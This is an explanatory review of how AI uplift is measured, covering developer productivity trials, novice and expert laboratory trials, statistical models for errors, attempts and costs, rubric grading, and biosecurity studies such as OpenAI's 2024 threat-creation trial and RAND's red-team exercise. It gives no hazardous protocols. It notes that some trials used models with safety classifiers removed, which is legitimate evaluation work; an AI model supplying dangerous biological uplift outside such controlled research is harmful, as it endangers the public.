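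Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw average times differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the AI tasks were, by chance, somewhat harder. The researchers corrected for this by including the forecasts in a regression on log completion time, which gave the 19% estimate.

Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers down more on work they knew well. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers caution that these explanations for the slowdown are speculative, because the trial was too small to test them separately. They expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers, and the tools in the trial are now well over a year old.

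### Felt and measured savings

Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, their later estimate implies 48 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 71 minutes. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

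The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the work feel quicker, though the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

This makes surveys of time saved hard to trust. In a 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Opinions also changed during the novice laboratory trial. Participants with LLMs rated them less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while participants without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

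### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' completion times by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

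The results are consistent with AI having started to save time, but both intervals include zero, and the researchers consider the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

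If developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is too low, even when the remaining tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds two of those four from the study, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up.

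Unfinished work may have added to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, as in the invented cloning example. Task times were also hard to measure when developers did something else while AI agents worked in the background.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and fixed tasks instead of ones that developers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but it would reduce the trial's statistical power and lead more developers to refuse to join.

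### Applying this to laboratory work

Much of METR's method would work in a laboratory. Before they are assigned to an arm, biologists could forecast how long a cloning task will take them. If these forecasts were as accurate as the developers', including them in the analysis would remove roughly a third of the variation in completion times, so the trial would need about a third fewer people. Researchers would also have good reason to time participants rather than rely on the participants' impressions.

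Trials with biologists are also likely to have this recruitment problem. As AI becomes part of ordinary research, the biologists who gain most from it may be the least willing to give it up for a trial. A short trial in which the researchers choose the task would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because people could still decline to join.

The size and direction of the developers' result don't carry over to biologists. The developers were working on code they knew extremely well, whereas a biologist in an uplift study may be using an unfamiliar technique, where AI could help more. Developers can also test a change in minutes and try again, but a biologist may discover a mistake only after an overnight incubation, so one good warning or piece of bad advice can shorten or lengthen the task by days.

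Repeated measurement is also harder. METR got 246 measurements from 16 people because the tasks were short, whereas a biologist might complete only a few cloning projects in a month. People will also probably be faster the second time they do the same task. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a writing experiment, participants took 36.2% less time on the second day, when they had AI. Because the AI session always came second, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of practice. A trial that tests each expert with and without AI needs to randomise the order and use different but matched tasks.

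### Timed studies of life-science professionals

No laboratory trial of experts is available, so the closest evidence comes from desk work. OpenAI's 2024 trial timed biologists with doctorates on written tasks and found no significant time saving. The closest recent studies with harmless tasks involve health professionals working with documents.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial from 2026, timed four doctors and a pharmacist as they extracted data from papers on infectious diseases. They took 27.5 minutes on average with an LLM and 34.5 without. After allowing for differences between people and between papers, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so this trial, with five participants and 20 timed tasks, could not establish whether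 the LLM saved time.

*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (2025) has more measurements and a clearer result. Drug company staff who document reports of side effects took an average of 22.25 minutes per case without the tool (48 cases) and 16.97 minutes with it (74 cases). A log-time regression that adjusted for other features of the cases estimated a saving of 23.3% (confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%). The times also varied less with the tool, with a standard deviation of 3.5 minutes instead of 7.6. This was repetitive office work that suits a specialised writing tool, so the result offers little guidance about solving an unfamiliar laboratory problem.

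Evidence from students and trainees is sparse and inconsistent. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, includes six studies that timed 212 participants. In one, an AI aid for reading medical images greatly lengthened the task, while the other comparisons showed no clear difference. The reviewers had very low certainty in all of these results. *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback*, a review of medical imaging education, includes only one study that measured time objectively. In that study, trainees with an LLM completed each case report 162 seconds faster.

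## What do error counts, attempts and costs add?

The same completion time can have different causes. Two biologists may each take ten days to clone a gene, one because she works slowly and the other because his first two attempts failed. Counting errors and attempts distinguishes these cases, and adding up costs shows how much the failures matter.

### Counting errors

An error count is the number of mistakes a participant makes, such as adding the wrong enzyme or mislabelling a tube. The count depends on how much work the participant does. Suppose a biologist without AI makes two errors in five steps and gives up, while one with AI makes three errors in fifteen steps. The second biologist made more errors in total but half as many per step (0.2 instead of 0.4). Errors per attempted step is therefore usually a better measure than errors per person.

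The simplest statistical model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If experts average λ errors, the probability that one of them makes exactly k errors is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

With an average of three errors, about 5% of experts would make none and 8% would make six or more. To compare two arms, researchers fit the model

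log(expected errors) = a + b × AI + log(steps attempted)

As in the log-time regression, e^b is the ratio between the arms, so a value of 0.67 means that people with AI make a third fewer errors per step.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but this is rarely true of error counts from people who differ in skill. Suppose half the experts average one error and the other half average five. The overall mean is three, but the variance is seven. A Poisson analysis would treat the variance as three and so overstate the precision of the results. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 20% of the time.

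The negative binomial model corrects this by adding a parameter, α, for differences between people. The variance becomes μ + αμ², where μ is the mean. In this example, α is 0.44. When α is zero, the model is the same as the Poisson.

The table shows how many people a trial would need per arm for 80% power if AI cut everyone's errors by a third, from an average of three to two.

| Participants | Comparing error counts | Comparing the share who make no errors |
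|---|---|---|
| All equally careful | 40 | 176 |
| Half average one error, half average five | 82 | 362 |

Differences in skill double the number of people needed, but in both rows a study that counts errors needs less than a quarter as many people as one that records pass or fail.

### When errors differ in gravity

A raw count gives every error the same weight. Suppose a biologist without AI makes six small errors while cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein, and each takes 15 minutes to fix. A biologist with AI makes only one such error but also chooses the wrong piece of DNA, which wastes three days. The error count falls from six to two, but the time lost rises from an hour and a half to more than three days.

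Researchers can avoid this by sorting errors into classes, such as harmless, repairable and fatal to the attempt, and reporting a rate for each. They could also weight each error by the time needed to repair it, which gives a single figure but relies more heavily on judgement. Either way, they should define the classes or weights before the trial, and the people who apply them shouldn't know which arm a participant is in. (Fatal errors in written plans, called critical failures, have become an outcome in their own right.)

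One error can also cause others. If someone picks the wrong piece of DNA, every later step will be wrong in a sense, and an observer could record one error or five. Counting only the original mistake makes the errors closer to independent, as the Poisson model requires.

AI can prevent some errors and cause others, and a total error count doesn't separate the two. In early sessions of the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of errors in each part of the task, ideally with several observers working independently.

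### Counting attempts

The number of attempts is how many times a participant tries a task before succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the average number needed is 1/p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail.

Suppose a biologist is joining the fluorescent-protein gene to several other pieces of DNA, and each attempt has a 5% chance of working. On average she will need 20 attempts. Her chance of at least one success is about 40% after ten attempts and about 51% after fourteen, so about half of the biologists in this position would succeed by the fourteenth attempt. The average is higher because a few unlucky people need 50 or more.

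The formula also shows why pass/fail results depend on how many attempts a study allows. The table compares this biologist with one who uses AI, which doubles the chance of success to 10%.

| Attempts allowed | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

AI has the same effect in every row, and it halves the average number of attempts from 20 to 10. A study that allowed 50 attempts and recorded only the final result would find almost no uplift.

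Real attempts are seldom independent. People learn from failure, which raises p, or they repeat a mistake they haven't noticed, which keeps it at zero. If half of the biologists had a 10% chance on each attempt and the other half were using the wrong DNA, the average chance on a first attempt would still be 5%. But after fourteen attempts only 39% would have succeeded, compared with 51% if every biologist had a 5% chance each time, and the share could never exceed half.

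Researchers must also decide what counts as an attempt. Someone who sends four clones for sequencing on the same day might have made one attempt or four. As with completion times, averaging attempts only over people who succeeded leaves out those who tried many times and failed.

### Counting costs

The main costs of a laboratory task are labour, materials and AI. Labour cost is the hours worked multiplied by an hourly wage. Materials include enzymes, cells and sequencing. AI providers charge a subscription or a fee per token, which is a fragment of text.

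Cost per success is an arm's total spending, including on failures, divided by its number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and people keep trying until they succeed, the expected cost per success is c/p. The figures in this cloning example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per attempt, at $40 an hour | $480 | $400 |
| Materials per attempt | $120 | $120 |
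| AI use per attempt | $0 | $5 |
| Total per attempt | $600 | $525 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per success | $1,200 | $700 |

AI lowers the cost per attempt by 12.5%, but it lowers the cost per success by 42% because there are fewer failed attempts to pay for. Researchers should publish the hours, materials and tokens used alongside the total cost, so that readers can recalculate it when prices change or for someone who doesn't pay wages.

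A chatbot usually adds little to the total cost. In the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, the heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $28 at an assumed price of $20 per million. AI agents that work unattended for hours could cost far more.

The time or money spent per success is an unreliable measure when few people succeed. Participants in the same trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or 148 hours. Only five people in the internet-only arm and four in the LLM arm completed the three core tasks. If attendance was equal in the two arms, each completion took about 2,250 participant-hours with the internet alone and 2,850 with LLMs. Two more successes in the LLM arm would have lowered its figure to 1,900 hours, below that of the internet-only arm.

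### The Active Site trial

The novice trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, has the richest laboratory data on attempts and partial progress. Participants had goals but no protocols, so they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts and work on several tasks at once.

The LLM arm could use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. Participants in both arms had four hours of training in using LLMs before randomisation, so a difference in training can't explain a difference in results.

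The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. The completion rate was 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). LLMs could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary, notes that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The next table gives the results by task, with the internet arm first and the LLM arm second in each cell. The milestone is an intermediate goal the researchers set before the trial.

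| Task | Succeeded | Reached the milestone | Median attempts | Average days to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% / 82% | – | 8 / 5 | 14.5 / 11.3 |
| Cell culture | 55% / 69% | 65% / 75% | 4 / 3 | 39.3 / 33.3 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% / 16% | 24% / 29% | 2 / 2 | 41.8 / 42.2 |
| Virus production | 12% / 18% | 13% / 13% | 2 / 2 | 37.0 / 35.6 |
| RNA measurement | 7% / 10% | 9% / 18% | 2 / 2 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

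The times in days are restricted means, with a shorter limit for tasks that began later in the trial, so they can be compared between arms but not between tasks.

The results are clearest for cell culture, where LLM users succeeded more often and about six days sooner than the internet arm, with a median of three attempts instead of four. The time difference is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but the difference in success rates just misses the usual threshold (P = 0.059). Half of the LLM arm had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet arm by day 45.

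These findings are weaker than they look because the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The success rate, time and attempts for cell culture also come from the same people doing the same work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture success rate was 80% with LLMs and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But attendance could depend on how well participants' work was going, so random assignment does not fully protect this comparison from bias.

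The attempt counts are hard to interpret. The largest fall in the trial was for measuring small volumes, from a median of eight attempts to five. For the three hardest tasks, the median was two in both arms, although fewer than one participant in five succeeded. Hong and colleagues call the figure the median number of attempts to succeed, which suggests that it leaves out participants who never did. If so, the low medians show only that the few who succeeded needed few attempts, and they don't measure how likely an attempt was to work.

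### Progress through 22 steps

The researchers tracked progress at 22 steps, from starting each task to meeting its full standard, and LLM users were ahead at 21 of them. Active Site counts 17 steps in its summary and puts LLM users ahead at 16. In both versions, the exception is the final step of molecular cloning.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. Nobody can reach the fifth without passing the first four. If each step were a separate coin toss, a given arm would lead at 21 or more by luck only about five times in a million. But suppose 60 people in one arm start a task and 50 in the other, and in both arms half of those remaining drop out at each step. The first arm will be ahead at every step, although the arms differ only in how many people started.

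The ordinal model avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached in a task, so its probabilities of 81% to 96% are a better guide to the evidence than the 21 steps.

The first steps also measure activity more than ability. For three of the tasks, these steps were starting the task, asking for materials and asking for the correct materials. In molecular cloning, LLM users made their first request sooner than internet users but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Timing only the first request would have shown a benefit that did not extend to requesting the correct materials.

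The data on steps showed that more people started tasks and got through the early stages with LLMs, which final success alone could not show. This early progress could matter if people had more than eight weeks, but the trial cannot show how many would eventually have finished.

### A pooled estimate

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects and the probability of each. The model assumes that the effects of LLMs on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the others. It also allows for some participants being better than others at all the tasks.

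The model estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people in the LLM arm completed them. This estimate is above 1 because the model also uses partial successes, such as completing cell culture but not cloning.

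The estimate makes a very large effect unlikely, which was useful to learn because many experts had expected more. It doesn't establish that LLMs helped, because the interval includes zero effect and modest harm. The researchers also chose the statistical model after seeing the results. The "typical task" is generalised from only five tasks, and participants could choose which of them to work on. The tasks were also partly linked. Nobody could start virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so people who finished cell culture sooner had longer to work on the virus.

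The trial provides little evidence about how much experts would gain. Previous biology experience didn't predict success at cell culture, but the participants all had too little of it for the comparison to apply to people with doctorates.

### What the chat transcripts add

The counts don't explain why LLMs helped so little with cloning. Novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, or they may have used the models badly. Two in five people in the LLM arm never uploaded an image to the models. However, heavier users had no clearly better chance of success at cell culture than lighter users.

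Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analysed the transcripts, and their analysis suggests that the models' incorrect advice was a barrier as well as a lack of hands-on skill. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

This fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the cloning task, where models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. It also gives reason to doubt that attempts are independent. A novice who follows wrong advice about which DNA to use will fail on every attempt, however carefully he works, until someone or something corrects the mistake.

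The analysis suggests that the trial's results depend heavily on the models available at the time, and that newer models might help more with cloning. But better advice doesn't guarantee more successful clones, because people still have to ask the right question and carry out the answer. A new trial could measure both the accuracy of the advice and what participants achieve with it. This would be a lot of work, since the first trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR.

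### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller, but it illustrates how a second attempt can hide a difference. Ten novices had to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three, so the ratio between the groups fell from 3 to 1.3. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other group.

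None of these differences can be distinguished from chance. For the first attempt, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.52. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the second-attempt results reflect the experts' help as well as the AI system's.

The day-by-day results show more clearly where people failed. On their first attempt, nine of the ten people completed the first day, four of those nine completed the second, and all four completed the third. Because people who failed on the second day didn't go on, the pilot couldn't test whether AI would have helped them with the third.

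Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing future tasks into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In a cloning trial, for example, researchers could give everyone correctly assembled DNA before the next stage. Every participant would have results for each segment, and an early lead would not carry over to later ones. But the study would no longer measure how many people could complete the whole task without such help.

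### Measuring physical yield

Some laboratory results are already continuous, such as the amount of protein in a sample or the number of correct clones from a reaction. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest measuring the yield of a non-toxic substitute when the threat model involves someone who needs a minimum quantity of a substance.

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method for cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers measured efficiency as the number of clones with the correct sequence from a fixed amount of DNA. GPT-5's best method produced 79 times as many of these clones as the standard one.

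In each round, the model proposed eight to ten versions of the reaction that joins the DNA, scientists tried them, and the best results went into its next prompt. It proposed 44 versions over five rounds. It also suggested 13 ways of getting the DNA into bacteria, all in a single round. The best joining reaction improved efficiency 2.6-fold, and the best way of getting DNA into bacteria improved it 36-fold.

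The researchers first measured each version only once, so some of the highest scores were probably partly due to luck. When they retested the top eight reactions, many showed smaller gains. The 79-fold figure is more reliable than the early results because it comes from three later repeats of the combined method.

The experiment still does not measure uplift, because it compared an AI-designed method with a standard one and had no arm working without AI. The scientists carried out GPT-5's proposals and supplied the data but did not try to improve the method themselves, so nobody knows what they would have achieved without AI in the same number of rounds. The three repeats show that the method works consistently in that laboratory, but not how results vary between people.

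How much a 79-fold gain in yield improves the chance of success also depends on the starting yield. If a standard reaction produces an average of 100 correct clones, a biologist who needs one already has more than enough, and 7,900 would not help her. If a difficult reaction averages 0.05 correct clones, she has about a 5% chance of getting at least one under the Poisson model. A 79-fold gain would raise the average to nearly four and her chance of success to 98%, so she would almost always succeed on the first attempt instead of needing about 20 attempts on average.

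OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most uses, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. The company also warns that the gains are specific to its experimental setup, so more difficult cloning might not show the same improvement.

Researchers could turn the experiment into an uplift trial by randomly assigning biologists to improve the same harmless method with or without AI. Everyone would have the same budget and number of rounds. The outcome would be the logarithm of each person's final yield, measured in new repeat runs. The sample size would be the number of biologists, not the number of reactions.

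## How is the quality of a written protocol graded?

A written protocol has no yield to measure, so a trial that ends with one needs judges to grade it. Judges usually work from a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. Many results on expert uplift are scores of this kind.

### Building a rubric

Suppose biologists write a plan for cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein, and judges mark it out of ten with this invented rubric.

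| The plan includes | Points |
|---|---|
| The correct gene and a suitable ring of DNA to carry it | 3 |
| A workable way to copy the gene | 2 |
| A workable way to join the gene to the ring | 2 |
| A way to get the DNA into bacteria | 1 |
| A sequencing check on the result | 2 |

Someone has to choose the weights, which reflect how much each item matters. For *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 life-science tasks for testing AI models, Liu, Ho and colleagues had 173 scientists with doctorates write the tasks and their rubrics, which average 25 items each. Reviewers checked that each question asked for everything its rubric rewarded. A trial needs the same check, because participants may leave out something they know if they aren't asked for it.

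Rubric items can also come from real laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks with rubrics, based on the changes scientists made when they adapted published protocols for their own experiments. A grader gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and multiplies the mark by the item's weight. The team chose this coarse scale to make grading by a language model more consistent.

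Some rubrics subtract points for mistakes. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes and adapts protocols, uses a 100-point rubric with five parts. In one part, a protocol starts with 30 points and loses 1, 2 or 4 for each defect. Each defect counts in only one part of the rubric.

### When an early step fails

If judges simply add up the points in the cloning example, a plan with the wrong gene and no other mistakes scores 7 out of 10. That score meets the 70% pass mark that Liu and colleagues use, although nobody who followed the plan would get the right protein.

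One solution is to make later points depend on earlier ones, so that this plan scores zero. Under the accuracy rubric in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in the same category. Anthropic's later rubric also identifies critical failures, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

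A dependent score better reflects whether a plan would work, but it can be less sensitive. Suppose a plan has five independent steps worth one point each, and AI raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%. Adding up the points gives averages of 4.0 without AI and 4.5 with it. With a dependent score that stops counting at the first mistake, the averages are 2.7 and 3.7, so the gain is about twice as large. But people's scores vary much more, so a trial would need about 57 people per arm instead of 40 for 80% power.

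### Agreement between judges

If two judges grade the same plans separately, researchers can see how much a grade depends on the judge. For example, each judge might decide whether the same 50 cloning plans would work.

| | Judge B: would work | Judge B: would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: would work** | 25 | 5 |
| **Judge A: would fail** | 5 | 15 |

The judges agree on 40 plans, or 80%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each of them approves 60% of the plans. If they approved plans at random at that rate, they would both approve 36% and both reject 16%, and so agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

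κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If each judge approved 45 of the 50 plans and they never rejected the same one, they would agree on 80%, but kappa would be −0.11. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse microscope images, a model and a human expert agreed on 97% of the critical rubric items, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert had failed just 8 of the 221 items, and the model also failed four of those. A judge who passed every item would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time.

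For marks out of ten, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 7 and 8 the same as one between 2 and 9. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, usually in proportion to the square of the difference.

Averaging several judges' marks reduces the random error. In the earlier example where disagreement made up 40% of the variance, a trial with one judge per plan needed about 105 people per arm. With two independent judges it would need about 84.

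Averaging marks doesn't remove a consistent difference in strictness between judges. If a strict judge marks most of the internet-only plans and a lenient one marks most of the AI plans, the results will show uplift even if the AI didn't help. Each judge should mark plans from both arms, in random order and without knowing which arm they came from. Judges should also record their marks before discussing them, or researchers can't tell how well the judges agreed.

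### Unequal steps on the scale

As with other graded scores, a one-point gain on a score out of ten may not always represent the same amount of improvement. On a cloning plan, going from 3 to 4 might mean adding a missing temperature, while going from 7 to 8 might mean correcting the one mistake that would have ruined the experiment.

Suppose two plans in one arm both score 5, and two in the other score 2 and 8. Both arms average 5, but if a plan must score at least 8 to work, only the second arm has produced a working plan.

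Ordinal methods, such as the Mann–Whitney test, use only the order of the scores. The test compares every plan in one arm with every plan in the other. Suppose three plans written with AI score 4, 7 and 8, and three written without it score 3, 5 and 7. Of the nine possible pairs, the AI plan is better in six and worse in two, and one pair is a tie. Counting the tie as half gives 6.5 out of 9, so a randomly chosen AI plan has a 72% chance of beating a randomly chosen plan from the other arm. Changing the gaps between scores doesn't change this figure, as long as the order stays the same.

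Ordinal regression can also take account of other information, such as a participant's experience. The usual model is

log(odds of scoring at least k) = a_k + b × AI

with a separate constant a_k for each mark k. The odds ratio, e^b, is the same at every mark. If it is 2, and half of the internet-only arm scores at least 5, then 67% of the AI arm will do so. If 10% of the internet-only arm scores at least 8, the figure with AI will be 18%. The model fits badly if AI helps only weak participants, because the odds ratio would then be larger at low marks than at high ones.

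Ordinal methods use the order of scores and ignore the size of the gaps between them, which loses little statistical power. When scores are normally distributed with few ties, the Mann–Whitney test is about 95% as efficient as comparing averages. But ordinal methods can't show whether an improvement is large enough to matter, which depends on what people could do with the better plan.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial

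In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 was a research model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with safeguards, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model.

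The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so that the answers couldn't be combined into a complete plan. Participants did the tasks in random order in a session of up to five hours.

The trial had five measures:

- accuracy, or whether the answer included all the key steps
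- completeness, or whether it included the details needed to carry them out
- innovation, or whether it offered new approaches
- time taken
- difficulty, as rated by the participant

All measures except time were scored from 1 to 10. An expert with a doctorate in virology graded the first three without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert then confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them. Because the second expert didn't grade independently, the scores don't show how much the two experts would have disagreed.

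Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. The gains for students were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time in either group, made answers more innovative, or made the tasks feel easier. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average.

None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups give 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%. With 25 people per arm, an effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations for a one-sided test at that threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 0.7 without the correction. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It repeated the analysis with the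 Mann–Whitney test and again found nothing significant, so the null result did not depend on treating the points as equally spaced.

OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple tests. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the uncorrected test was the right one. He wrote that the correction guards against searching many comparisons for a chance result, whereas the whole study was about whether a language model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the correction was the main objection in public criticism of the study.

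OpenAI listed five measures without ranking them, so choosing one after seeing the results would bring back the risk of a false positive, even though Marcus is right that total accuracy was an obvious main outcome. Researchers can avoid this dispute by naming one main outcome before the trial. OpenAI also pointed out that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to accept a less strict threshold when the purpose is early warning.

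### Cutting the same scores at 8 out of 10

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. In principle only a 10 meant success, but OpenAI considered scores close to 10 concerning too. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. When OpenAI counted each expert's high scores across the five tasks, the effect was moderately large but also not significant.

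Marcus notes that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached the cutoff with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. He suggests reading this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. But Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.35, and two fewer successes with GPT-4 would have halved the ratio.

He also notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But like the steps in the novice trial, the tasks aren't independent, because the same people did all five.

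Moving the cutoff from 7 to 8 made little difference. Cutoffs of 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on four of the tasks. Applying a cutoff discards information, as the earlier calculations showed, so these results can't rule out the gain in average accuracy. OpenAI didn't know what level of improvement would be dangerous, and couldn't determine it from either the average or the cutoff.

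### RAND's red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no benefit from AI. Their study for RAND had twelve teams of three people play attackers and write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so not all participants were biologists.

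Four judges rated each plan's biology and four rated its operations, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then calculated a viability score:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

This geometric mean penalises imbalance. A plan that scores 3 on both parts has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. The formula reflects that an attack needs both parts to work, but it assumes that the distances between points on the scale are meaningful.

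The judges first scored the plans separately. Then they met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and submitted final scores. Discussion can correct a judge's misunderstanding, but the final scores are no longer independent, and a persuasive judge can influence everyone else.

Plans written with a language model had an average viability of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans from internet-only teams. The difference of 0.22 points was not significant (p = 0.64). The teams' published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a gain of more than half a point. The upper end of the interval is just below the gains OpenAI found for experts, although points on the two scales may not be comparable.

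Mouton and colleagues estimate that the study could have detected a change of about one point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant in this sample, so the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of that size.

Differences between teams mattered more than access to AI. An extra team of people skilled with language models had the highest score, 5.24, which the researchers attributed mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Comparing this score directly with the others is misleading, because the team finished late and its plan didn't go through the judges' discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

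OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and different tasks might explain why its study and RAND's reached different conclusions. One of the models in RAND's study refused many detailed questions. Both studies used models from 2023, so neither shows what current models can do.

### Longer answers

AI can raise a completeness score without helping people know more. In OpenAI's trial, participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI warned that people who use only the internet sometimes leave out details they found, even ones they consider important.

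Suppose a rubric lists 20 details and each participant finds 12 of them, with or without AI. If participants write down 70% of what they find without AI and 90% with it, the average scores will be 8.4 and 10.8. The trial would show a gain of 2.4 points, even though participants with AI found no more details than those without it.

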